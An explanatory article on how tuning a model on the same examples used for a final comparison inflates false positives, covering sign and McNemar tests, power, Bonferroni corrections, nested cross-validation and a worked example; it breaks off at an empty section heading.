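# Tuning on evaluation data: how it multiplies model comparisons, and how a separate tuning subset protects the final significance test

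## Comparing two models on a limited set of examples

Tuning on evaluation data means adjusting a machine-learning model based on its scores on the same examples that are later used as evidence that it beats another model. Researchers usually compare models by running them on the same set of questions or labelled cases and counting the correct answers. Before that, they try several versions of their own model and keep the one that scores best. If they do both on the same examples, part of the winning margin may be luck, and the statistical tests meant to rule out luck become unreliable. The usual remedy is to tune on some of the examples and keep the rest for one final test. The amount of harm depends on how much luck affects the scores.

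### The noise in a score

A model's accuracy on 1,000 questions is an estimate of the share it would get right among all questions of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. Another draw would give a somewhat different score for the same model. The standard error measures how far such scores typically scatter around the true value. For answers that are simply right or wrong it is

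$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of questions. At 70% on 1,000 questions the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The customary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a score of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy of anything from about 67% to 73%. Because $n$ stands under a square root, halving the noise takes four times as many questions. HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, has only 164 of them, and there the same 70% would come with a standard error of 3.6 points.

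Both scores in a comparison are noisy. Suppose one model gets 72% on its 1,000 questions and another gets 70% on a different 1,000. The standard error of the gap is then about 2 points, as large as the gap itself, so the result is only weak evidence that the first model is better. Researchers normally reduce this noise by giving both models the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard for both, so much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated how many questions were needed to compare 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard. Accounting for the pairing reduced the number by a median factor of 2.15.

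### The paired sign test

The simplest test for comparing two models on the same examples requires only counting. Each example falls into one of four groups: both models are right, both are wrong, only model A is right, or only model B is right. The researcher discards the first two groups because they don't help determine which model is better.

Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, a methods paper for data-mining researchers, takes a case with 50 disagreements, of which model A wins 35 and model B wins 15. The test begins with a null hypothesis, the assumption that the two models are equally accurate. If they are, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that 50 fair tosses give 35 or more heads is

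$$\sum_{s=35}^{50}\binom{50}{s}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{50} \approx 0.003$$

This number is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The researcher compares it with a threshold chosen beforehand, conventionally 0.05. Since 0.003 is far below 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference statistically significant. If A had won only 30 of the 50, the p-value would have been about 0.10, and equal accuracy would have remained plausible.

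Both p-values are one-sided because they count only outcomes that favour A. If there was no reason to expect A rather than B to win, the test should also count equally lopsided results in favour of B, which doubles the p-values to roughly 0.006 and 0.20. With this two-sided test, A must win at least 33 of the 50 disagreements for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level.

In a footnote, Salzberg defines a p-value as the probability that a result occurred by chance, which is a common mistake. The calculation assumes that chance alone is at work, so it cannot give the probability of that assumption. Raschka's (2018) review, *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, has the correct definition. A p-value of 0.10 means only that the data are not lopsided enough to settle whether the two models differ, not that they are equal.

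The 5% significance threshold limits how often a test comes out significant when the two models are equally good. Such a result is called a false positive, or Type I error. The limit holds for a single test that the researcher planned in advance.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is a near twin of the sign test that replaces the long sum with a short formula. With $b$ and $c$ for the numbers of disagreements that each model wins, the version in Salzberg's paper is

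$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If the models are equal, this quantity approximately follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Salzberg's 35 wins against 15 give 7.22, a significant difference. A split of 30 to 20 gives 1.62, which is not significant. Subtracting 1 corrects for fitting a smooth curve to whole-number counts, though some researchers leave it out. The formula is still in common use. For example, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies it to pairs of language models.

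Raschka has an example that shows why the disagreements matter more than the headline scores. Two models take a test of 10,000 examples and score 99.7% and 99.6%. The same two scores can arise in very different ways:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 9,945 | 9,959 |
| Only model 1 right | 25 | 11 |
| Only model 2 right | 15 | 1 |
| Both models wrong | 15 | 29 |
| p-value, McNemar's test without the correction | 0.11 | 0.004 |

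Model 1 is ahead by ten examples in both cases. A fair coin would produce a split of 25 to 15 fairly often, but rarely one of 11 to 1. The chi-squared approximation is rough with counts this small, so Raschka recommends computing the exact binomial probability instead, which is about 0.15 for the first split and 0.006 for the second. StatsDirect notes in *McNemar Chi-square and Exact test for Matched Pairs* that this exact form of McNemar's test is the same as the sign test.

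The choice between the two versions of the test rarely changes whether a difference counts as significant, but it can. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 questions about how everyday situations continue, Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between the language models gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. The uncorrected chi-square version gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, which fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. Both p-values come from the same results, so it would be odd to claim that one model is better because of the first.

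### Power

Besides producing false positives, a significance test can miss a real difference between two models, and on small sets of examples it usually will. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for a power of 80%.

If two models disagree on five examples and one model wins all five, the two-sided p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 0.0625, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. Winning six out of six gives 0.031, which is. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents on sets of 60 tasks, notes that an observed gain must therefore be at least six tasks, or 10 percentage points, to reach significance. If an agent's true improvement is 5 points, the test detects it about 8% of the time, even assuming the improved agent never fails a task that the old one solved. Detecting that improvement with 80% power would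 have required 157 tasks.

For larger sets there is a convenient formula. If $d$ is the share of examples on which two models disagree, the smallest gap that the test detects with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold is approximately

$$2.80\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the power. On 1,000 questions, the smallest detectable gap is about 2 points if two models disagree on 5% of the questions, and about 4 points if they disagree on 20%. Similar models, such as two versions of one model, are therefore easier to tell apart than unrelated models with the same gap between them. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of claimed improvements in video question answering, uses this formula to argue that a report of "no significant difference" on 200 items establishes very little. That seems right, because with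 20% disagreement the smallest detectable gap on 200 items is nearly 9 points.

Miller reaches a similar figure with a related method. Under his assumptions, detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. Many contain fewer. The language benchmark *PolyRoute* (2026) has 322 test items, and its five best fine-tuned systems lie within 2.8 points of one another. At its stricter significance threshold of 0.01, the smallest detectable gap among those systems is 3.6 points, so the order of the top five is mostly undetermined. *PolyRoute* also declines to rank systems within each language, where only about 26 items are available.

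### How Dietterich judged the tests

A significance test has the intended 5% false positive rate only if its assumptions hold, and researchers in the 1990s often used tests whose assumptions their experiments violated. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) compared five tests experimentally to see which could be trusted.

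To count false positives, he constructed pairs of learning algorithms that were exactly equal. He first simulated a pair on an imaginary population of examples. Algorithm A made more errors on one half of the population and algorithm B on the other, so they tied overall, but almost any random sample would slightly favour one of them. He then took two real algorithms, a decision-tree program called C4.5 and the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new case like the most similar stored case. On each of three tasks, he damaged the better algorithm until their average accuracies matched. He drew many random data sets, ran the tests on them and counted the significant results, all of which were false positives. To measure power, he did less damage, leaving a gap of known size, and counted how often each test detected it.

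Two common tests produced too many false positives in some of these conditions, and Dietterich advised against ever using them. One treated the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of examples. The other was a t-test, a standard test on averages, over repeated random splits of the same data, and its false positives grew more frequent as the number of splits increased. A t-test over ten-fold cross-validation, in which the algorithm trains on nine tenths of the data and is tested on the remaining tenth, ten times over, had the most power but up to twice the intended rate of false positives. McNemar's test never exceeded the 5% target for false positives in his experiments. His new test, built on five rounds of two-fold cross-validation, was also acceptable and slightly more powerful than McNemar's, but it requires training each algorithm ten times.

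He recommended the new test for algorithms that are practical to run ten times and McNemar's test for those that can run only once. He called these conclusions tentative because they rested on two algorithms and three data sets. He also pointed out that McNemar's test compares two finished models, so it does not capture how much the result would change with other training data or another random starting point. This limitation matters little to someone choosing between two finished models, but it is a serious one for someone claiming that one training method is better than another.

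Every test with an acceptable false-positive rate had low power. On a letter-recognition task with a few hundred training examples, these tests detected a difference of ten percentage points or more between two algorithms only about a third of the time.

### Settings and the three kinds of data

Dietterich's algorithms came with their settings already chosen, but in practice someone has to choose them. A setting, or hyperparameter configuration, is one full choice of the things a researcher can adjust around a model. For a neural network it includes the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's internal numbers. For a finished language model it may be the prompt (the instructions that precede each question) or the software that lets the model act as an agent. Raschka's simplest example is a variant of the nearest-neighbour method that takes a vote among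 the $k$ most similar stored cases. A new case may receive one label with $k=1$ and another with $k=5$, and training does not choose $k$.

In tuning, researchers try a setting, score it on some data, and use the score to decide what to keep or what to try next. Each try is a tuning round, and there may be three rounds or several hundred.

Good practice divides the examples into three parts, usually at random. The model learns from the training data. The tuning subset is used only for choosing settings. Salzberg calls it the "tuning" set, but in most later papers it is called the validation set, development set or dev set. The final evaluation set, also called the test set or the holdout, is kept for the concluding comparison and never used for tuning. Someone who changes only the prompt of a finished language model may have no training data, but still needs the other two sets.

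In the procedure Raschka describes, the researcher trains a model on the training data under each candidate setting, scores all of them on the tuning subset and picks the best. The researcher may then retrain with the winning setting on the training data and the tuning subset together, so that the tuning examples are not wasted. The researcher scores the resulting model on the final evaluation set only once, at the end, because repeated use would tend to make the estimate too optimistic. When the total number of examples is fixed, a larger tuning subset leaves fewer for the final comparison, which increases the standard error and the smallest gap that the test can detect.

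## Salzberg's 1997 paper: each adjustment counts as an experiment

The 5% limit on false positives applies to a single test planned in advance. Someone who tries ten settings and compares each with a rival model on the same evaluation examples has run ten tests, and any of them can produce a false positive. Salzberg wanted researchers to count these tests, but he also recommended a procedure that makes it unnecessary to count tuning rounds.

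### The family-wise error rate

Suppose a researcher compares several pairs of models and no pair really differs. A test at threshold $a$ correctly finds no difference with probability $1-a$. If the researcher runs $n$ independent tests, all of them come out right with probability $(1-a)^n$. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate because it applies to the whole family of tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, it is 5% for one test, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty.

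The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so with $n$ tests at threshold $a/n$, the probability of at least one false positive is at most $n \times a/n = a$.

This argument does not require the tests to be independent, which is useful because they rarely are. Two settings of one algorithm make many of the same mistakes, so their false positives tend to occur together. The formula above then overstates the family-wise error rate, and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary, which lowers the power of each test.

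Salzberg's example was an unpublished study of 14 variations on several classification algorithms. The researchers compared each variation with a default classifier on 11 data sets, for a total of 154 comparisons. They called a difference significant if a two-sided t-test gave a p-value below 0.05. If no variation was really better or worse than the default, they should still have expected $154 \times 0.05 = 7.7$ significant results, and the chance of at least one was $1-0.95^{154}$, or 99.96%. Seven or eight significant differences would therefore have given no reason to think that any of them was real.

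To bring the family-wise error rate back to 5%, Salzberg solved $1-(1-a)^{154} = 0.05$ and got a threshold of about 0.0003, more than 150 times stricter than 0.05. He called this the Bonferroni adjustment, though statisticians usually name the exact solution for independent tests after Zbyněk Šidák. The usual Bonferroni method, dividing 0.05 by 154, also gives about 0.0003.

Salzberg called the calculation very rough because the 154 tests shared data. The expected number of false positives, 7.7, does not depend on the tests being independent, but the 99.96% chance of at least one does, and the true figure was probably somewhat lower. However, he thought the t-test was the wrong test for this design and likely to produce extra false positives.

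The same arithmetic applies to a research community. Salzberg imagined 100 people who separately compare two equally good algorithms. About five of them will find a difference at the 0.05 level and one at the 0.01 level. Those people will publish, and the rest will move on. Each person ran only one test and so had nothing to correct for. Exposing the error takes new data, because rerunning the same algorithms on the same public data gives the same result.

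Salzberg's advice had little effect at first. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, reviewed papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning from 1999 to 2003 and found the Bonferroni correction in only a few each year. Demšar considered the correction too drastic and recommended other tests for comparing several algorithms across many data sets.

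### Tuning as a series of uncounted tests

Salzberg thought tuning was a worse problem than the 154 comparisons, because the study showed those comparisons, while papers often leave tuning out. A researcher can adjust a neural network's learning rate, its architecture, and its momentum, which carries part of each training step into the next. The researcher can also change how the data are represented, for example by converting numbers into a few intervals. Salzberg argued that every adjustment should count as a separate experiment. A researcher who tries ten combinations would need a significance level of 0.005 to match a single experiment at 0.05.

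Running only one significance test, on the winning combination, does not avoid the problem of multiple comparisons if the researcher picked the winner by its score on the same examples. That test will usually come out significant whenever any of the ten would have. In a two-sided test, half of the false positives go against the new model, and nobody would pick those. Even counting only false wins, the chance of at least one in ten independent tries is $1-0.975^{10}$, or 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single test.

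The correction is easy to calculate for someone who knows the number of tries, but Salzberg observed that few experimenters, if any, kept careful count. Counting is even harder for borrowed algorithms, because their inventors may have tuned them on the same public data sets years earlier, and the new user can't know how much. Some of those data sets had been used heavily by 1997, and Robert Holte had collected as many as 75 published accuracy figures for a single one. Salzberg concluded that claims of statistical significance on such data were not valid.

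In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) extended the counting argument. Researchers who apply a correction normally count only the algorithms in the finished paper. To prevent false discoveries, they would also have to count every variation they tried and discarded during development. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues think this is not feasible and that attempting a correction is therefore probably fruitless.

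They also found that a correction based on the published algorithms alone gives unstable answers. They used the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's that compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/n$, the next with $0.05/(n-1)$, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. From results for 23 algorithms on 108 data sets, they picked four algorithms and added four others to the comparison, which can be chosen in 3,876 ways. Depending on the choice, the original four showed four different patterns of significant differences among themselves, although their results never changed. A researcher could therefore make a rival's advantage insignificant by adding suitable algorithms to the comparison.

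Their pessimism about counting seems right for people who tune by hand. A tuning program can record every try, but even a complete record may not be enough, because in adaptive tuning earlier scores decide which setting comes next. Different scores would have led to different settings. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to bound this effect. If $k$ yes-or-no answers can describe everything the researcher has learned from the data so far, there are at most $2^k$ possible next steps, and a safe correction must allow for all of them.

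Suppose a researcher runs ten tuning rounds and after each one notes only whether the score improved. The second setting is then one of two possibilities, the third is one of four and the tenth is one of 512. The researcher tried ten settings, but the procedure could have reached 1,023, so the guaranteed threshold is $0.05/1{,}023$, or about 0.00005. This is a worst case, and the real inflation is usually much smaller. Still, when the tuning is adaptive, dividing 0.05 by ten is not guaranteed to give a strict enough threshold.

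### How common separate tuning data was

The alternative is to tune on examples outside the test set. Salzberg cited a 1996 survey by Arthur Flexer of 43 experimental papers in leading neural-network journals. Only 3 of them used a separate data set for tuning. The other 40 either did not explain how they chose their settings or adjusted them after using the test set. Salzberg doesn't say how many did each, so the survey is stronger evidence of poor reporting than of tuning on test data.

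Thirty years later, tuning on evaluation data is easier to document because researchers publish their code. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known software that tunes models and reports their scores on the same labeled data. The official image-classification example for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, scores the model on the validation images after each pass through the training data and keeps the best version. The published code for three image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation images "test" in its output. The developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the version with the highest validation accuracy and reported scores on the same data.

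One reason is that some benchmark organisers keep the official test labels secret. Researchers then use the validation images of ImageNet, a large image collection, and the development questions of GLUE, a language benchmark, as substitute test sets. These are chosen examples, so they can't show whether the practice is more or less common than in Flexer's sample.

### A procedure for tuning and testing

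Salzberg believed that researchers could do "virtually unlimited tuning" without harming the final test. His recommended procedure uses cross-validation:

1. Pick the rival algorithms. The new algorithm's closest relative must be among them.
2. Pick a benchmark of the kind that the new algorithm should handle well, for example data with very many variables if it was designed for that.
3. Divide the data into $k$ parts, typically ten. For a small data set, use more parts so that more examples remain for training.
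4. Set aside one part and call the remaining data $T$. Divide $T$ into $T_1$ for training and $T_2$ for tuning.
5. Train on $T_1$, score on $T_2$, adjust the settings, and repeat as often as necessary.
6. Retrain with the best setting on the whole of $T$.
7. Measure accuracy on the part that was set aside. Then go back to step 4 with the next part until each has had its turn.
8. Average the $k$ accuracies, and compare the algorithms with the sign test or McNemar's test.

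The data set chosen in step 2 favours the new algorithm, so a win shows only that the algorithm is better on data of that kind. If the researcher uses several data sets, Salzberg recommends a Bonferroni correction for the number of data sets, which doesn't count tuning rounds. He also warns against repeating the whole cross-validation many times and treating each run as a new trial, since the runs all use the same examples.

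### Why the number of rounds does not matter

Salzberg did not prove that unlimited tuning is safe, but the proof for a single split of the data is short. Let $F$ be the final evaluation set. All training and tuning uses other examples, drawn independently of $F$, and produces a finished model $M$. This model depends on the tuning data and perhaps on random choices made during training and tuning, but not on $F$.

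Now take any particular model $m$ that is exactly as good as the rival. If the researcher had picked $m$ in advance, a test on $F$ at the 0.05 threshold would declare a difference with probability at most 0.05. The question is whether this still holds when $m$ is the outcome of tuning, and it does:

$$P(\text{significant on } F \mid M=m) = P(\text{significant on } F \text{ for } m) \le 0.05$$

The equality holds because $M$ and $F$ are independent. Learning that the tuning ended with $m$ gives no information about which examples are in $F$. The inequality is the ordinary guarantee for a single planned test. It holds for every model the tuning might have produced that is as good as the rival, so it also holds on average over those models. A significant result for a model that is truly better or worse than the rival is not a false positive, so such models can only lower the total.

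The argument does not depend on the number of tuning rounds or the method of tuning. A researcher may lower the learning rate because the last score fell, or use a program that chooses settings based on hundreds of earlier scores. All those scores come from the tuning data. The researcher may still overfit the tuning subset and choose a poor setting, but this makes the final model worse without adding false positives.

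If the researcher tunes on $F$ itself, the equality fails. Because $m$ won the tuning, $F$ is more likely to contain examples that happen to suit $m$, and the probability of a significant result rises above 0.05. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about adaptive analysis in general. Standard guarantees hold for any analysis fixed beforehand, but not for one chosen in response to the same data.

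### Conditions for the guarantee

The proof assumes that the examples are independent, that the final examples had no influence on the model, and that they are used only once. Each assumption is easy to violate by accident.

A random split does not always make the two parts independent. In *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, a guide for academic researchers, Lones (2021) warns about data augmentation, in which researchers enlarge a data set with altered copies of its examples. If they augment the data before splitting it, a copy of a training example can land in the final set. With measurements over time, a random split lets the model train on measurements taken later than those used to test it.

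Information about the test examples can influence a model even if no one trains on them. Lones's examples include rescaling variables with the average and range of the whole data set, and choosing the most predictive variables before setting the test examples aside. Salzberg required researchers to finalize all code changes, design decisions and settings before they had the test data. Hardt (2015) discusses machine-learning competitions in *The reusable holdout*. Once a team changes its model in response to its score on the holdout set, the model depends on those examples, and the set no longer gives the assurance it was meant to give.

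A researcher who returns to tuning after a disappointing final test therefore can't use the same examples for another valid test. Dwork and colleagues designed a program to avoid this problem by controlling access to the holdout set. The researcher submits a model, and the program compares its average score on the training data with its average on the holdout set. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that. If not, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added. Each answer reveals so little about the holdout examples that the researcher can't easily tune to them. According to Hardt, the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the number of holdout examples.

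A public benchmark does not meet the single-use condition even if each researcher uses it only once, because many people test on the same examples. The evidence suggests that this does less harm than Salzberg's verdict on public data implies. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants repeatedly checked their models against a public ranking, and the organisers then determined the final ranking on separate data, used once. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

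In Salzberg's procedure, the proof holds within each round of cross-validation, but the results of different rounds are not independent. Although the ten test parts don't overlap, any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their examples, and each example serves as a final test example in one round and as training or tuning data in the other nine. A sign test on the wins and losses from all ten rounds treats these results as independent, so the last step of the procedure has no strict guarantee, though it is far safer than tuning on the test data. A single split meets the proof's conditions exactly but uses a small data set less efficiently.

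### Tuning on pure noise

In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (2006), Varma and Simon of the US National Cancer Institute created data with no real pattern to measure how much tuning on evaluation data distorts error estimates. They were concerned with studies that predict a disease from the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Researchers in these studies often tried many settings, computed the cross-validated error for each, and reported the lowest one as the expected error on new patients.

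They simulated at least 1,000 data sets, each with two classes of 20 samples. Every sample had 6,000 random numbers in place of gene measurements, drawn from the same distribution for both classes. No classifier can do better than guessing on such data, so the true error is 50%.

They tuned two kinds of classifier. The first, shrunken centroids, computes an average profile for each class, pulls both profiles towards the overall average and assigns a new sample to the class with the nearer profile. They chose the strength of the pull by ten-fold cross-validation. The second, a support vector machine, finds the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin. They chose its two settings by leave-one-out cross-validation, where each sample in turn is the test set. They then built a classifier from all 40 samples with the winning settings and measured its true error on 20,000 new samples.

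With the best settings, the average cross-validated error was 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine. On the new samples, both were wrong 50% of the time. For shrunken centroids, the cross-validated error fell below 30% in 18.5% of the data sets, and each of those simulated studies would have reported a fairly accurate test for a disease that had no effect on the data.

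Varma and Simon explain this with a calculation. Suppose $K$ settings all have the same true error, and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it. If the estimates are independent, the lowest falls below the true error with probability $1-(1/2)^K$, which is 99.9% for ten settings. The size of the bias depends on how noisy the estimates are. They are very noisy with only 40 samples, and the bias would be much smaller with thousands.

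Their remedy was nested cross-validation, which has the same structure as Salzberg's procedure. An outer loop sets some samples aside, and an inner loop repeats the entire tuning on the rest. The researcher then scores the tuned classifier on the samples that played no part in choosing its settings. In their simulations the outer loop left out one sample at a time:

| Classifier and data | Type of cross-validation | Estimated error | True error |
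|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids, no signal | Ordinary | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine, no signal | Ordinary | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Shrunken centroids, no signal | Nested | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine, 10 informative genes | Nested | 35.3% | 32.0% |

The nested estimates are close to the true error but slightly pessimistic. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can explain the last row but not the third, because the true error on pure noise is 50% for any number of samples. A likelier cause in the third row is that leaving out one sample leaves 19 in its class and 20 in the other, which tilts the classifier slightly towards the wrong class.

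According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014), the statistician Mervyn Stone had described the same procedure as nested cross-validation before Varma and Simon. Their paper was valuable because it showed how large the bias could be. They studied only one sample size, but *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019) contains similar simulations with varying numbers of samples. Nested cross-validation and a plain split into training and test data gave chance-level results on noise at every size. Only methods that pooled training and test data scored better than chance.

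Researchers can run much the same check on real data. Salzberg described David Jensen's method of copying the data set, replacing the labels with random ones and repeating the whole analysis, including the tuning. Any accuracy above chance on the copy measures the bias of the procedure.

Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computation. For each candidate value of the shrinkage setting, Varma and Simon had to train 400 classifiers per data set, ten for each of the 40 left-out samples, where ordinary cross-validation needs ten. It also evaluates a procedure for producing classifiers rather than any single classifier, since each outer round may select different settings. Lones warns against picking the classifier from the highest-scoring round and reporting that score as its accuracy. That round may have had the easiest test examples, so a reliable accuracy estimate for its classifier requires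 examples that no round has used.

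## A worked example: twenty settings and 1,000 questions

An invented example shows how much statistical power each remedy loses. A researcher compares a new model with a baseline on 1,000 questions. The models disagree on 20% of them, which is realistic given that two methods in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* disagreed on 35 of 200 questions. The new model is truly 4 points better, so on average it wins 120 of the 200 disagreements and the baseline wins 80. The researcher tries 20 settings of the new model before claiming a win.

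### The power of a single planned test

Suppose first that the researcher fixed one setting in advance. The new model's expected lead is $120-80=40$ questions. If the models were equally accurate, the lead would behave like heads minus tails in 200 fair coin tosses, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.1. A test at the 0.05 threshold requires a lead of 1.96 standard deviations, or 27.7 questions. The expected lead is 0.87 standard deviations above that, so a normally distributed lead reaches significance about 81% of the time.

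In general, for a true gap $\delta$, a share $d$ of disagreements and $n$ questions, the power is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\delta\sqrt{n/d}-z\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $z$ is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05. Here $\delta\sqrt{n/d}$ is 2.83. Kotawala uses a slightly more exact variance, 0.1984 instead of 0.2 in this case, but the percentages come out the same. The formula approximates the chi-square version of the test. In Kotawala's simulations the exact version had about 3 points less power, so a researcher using the sign test would do slightly worse than the figures below.

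### Correcting for the rounds or splitting the questions

With 20 tuning rounds on all 1,000 questions, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0025 and raises the required $z$ to 3.02. The new model needs a lead of 42.8 questions to reach significance, more than its expected lead of 40. With 200 rounds, it needs a lead of 51.8.

The alternative is to tune on some of the questions and run one uncorrected test on the others. The final test then has fewer questions, so the expected lead and the required lead both shrink, but the expected lead shrinks faster.

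| Procedure | Expected lead | Lead needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test on 1,000 questions | 40 | 27.7 | 81% |
| 20 rounds on 1,000 questions, Bonferroni | 40 | 42.8 | 42% |
| 200 rounds on 1,000 questions, Bonferroni | 40 | 51.8 | 20% |
| Tuning on 200, one test on 800 | 32 | 24.8 | 72% |
| Tuning on 500, one test on 500 | 20 | 19.6 | 52% |

The researcher could also make up for the power lost to the correction by adding questions. For 80% power, a single test needs 981 questions, a test corrected for 20 rounds needs 1,867, and one corrected for 200 rounds needs about 2,500. The required number rises steeply at first and then slowly. Kotawala found that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies it by 2.11, and correcting for 200 by only about 2.6.

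In this table, tuning on 200 questions looks far better than correcting for 20 rounds, but the 72% applies only if tuning finds a setting 4 points better than the baseline. With 200 questions, it may not find one.

### Testing without a correction

Many researchers pick the best of the 20 settings on the 1,000 questions, then test it on the same questions at the 0.05 threshold without correcting for the 20 comparisons. If all the settings are truly equal to the baseline and the 20 tests are independent, the family-wise error rate is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The chance of at least one false win for the new model is $1-0.975^{20}$, or 40%, compared with 2.5% for a single test.

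The tests are not independent in practice, because all 20 settings answer the same questions and face the same baseline. If the baseline happens to do badly on this set, every setting looks good at once. The amount of overlap depends on how often the settings disagree with one another. If two settings disagree on a share $s$ of the questions, and each disagrees with the baseline on a share $d$, the correlation between their leads over the baseline is about

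$$1-\frac{s}{2d}$$

When both shares are 20%, the correlation is 0.5, the value used in the rest of this example. The chance of a false win then falls from 40% to about 21%, which is still eight times the rate for one planned test.

Real settings are often more alike than this. Mania et al. (2019) found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that models from a large hyperparameter search make very similar predictions. The five best fine-tuned systems in *PolyRoute* disagree on only 3.6% of items on average. Similar settings produce fewer false wins, but they also give the researcher fewer real alternatives to choose from.

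### Selection bias

The winning setting's score is also too high. Suppose all 20 settings have a true accuracy of 70%, so each score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.45 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score overstates the true accuracy by an average of $1.87\times1.45$, or 2.7 points. With 200 settings, the average overstatement is 4.0 points. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

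The 2.7 points is an upper limit for settings that answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which setting wins. The bias comes only from luck that differs between settings, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s/2n}$. If the settings disagree on 20% of the questions ($s = 0.2$), the standard deviation is 1 point and the bias is 1.9 points. At the 3.6% disagreement of the top *PolyRoute* systems, the bias would be 0.8 points.

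A bias of 1.9 points is nearly half of the 4-point gain the researcher hopes to detect. On a tuning subset of 200 questions, the bias is larger, about 4.2 points. The bias does no harm if the researcher reports only the score on the final evaluation set. The winner will usually score lower there than it did during tuning, but that drop is not evidence of a mistake.

### Whether the tuning finds the better setting

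Tuning is hardest when one setting is 4 points better than the baseline and the other 19 are only as good as the baseline. The researcher succeeds only if the better setting wins the tuning and then passes the final test. Let $p$ be the share of questions in the tuning subset and $\Delta = \delta\sqrt{n/d} = 2.83$. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that the better setting comes out on top is

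$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Phi(v)^{19}\,\varphi\!\left(v-\Delta\sqrt{2p}\right)dv$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Here $v$ stands for the better setting's tuning score, measured in units of the luck that the settings do not share. $\Phi(v)^{19}$ is the chance that all 19 others score lower, and the integral averages this over the scores that the better setting might get. Multiplying by the power of the final test gives the overall chance of success:

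| Tuning questions | Final questions | Tuning picks the better setting | Power of the final test | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 31% | 77% | 23% |
| 200 | 800 | 48% | 72% | 35% |
| 300 | 700 | 62% | 66% | 41% |
| 400 | 600 | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 500 | 500 | 81% | 52% | 42% |

The 200/800 split, which looked best when we took the better setting as given, now succeeds only about a third of the time. The corrected test on all 1,000 questions still has a 42% chance of detecting the one better setting, and no split improves on that by more than one percentage point.

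The split matters little once the tuning subset is large enough. Yin and Small (2026), in *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, found the same in their field and recommend any split that reaches 95% of the highest attainable power. In this example, tuning subsets of about 300 to 500 questions meet that standard. If good settings are rare, it is a mistake to keep the tuning subset small to protect the final test.

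At the other extreme, all 20 settings may share the 4-point gain, for example because the improvement comes from the new model and the settings hardly matter. Any choice is then a good one, and the 200/800 split succeeds 72% of the time. The corrected test on all 1,000 questions succeeds about 92% of the time, because each setting has a 42% chance of clearing the stricter bar and only one of the 20 needs to. This is higher than the 81% for a single setting planned in advance, because 20 tries give more chances for a lucky score. The luck does not make the conclusion false here, since every setting really is better, but it does inflate the reported gain.

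Real tuning falls between these two extremes. If the 20 settings are counted in advance, then in the worst case the Bonferroni correction does about as well as the best split, and in the best case it does much better.

### Carrying several candidates to the final test

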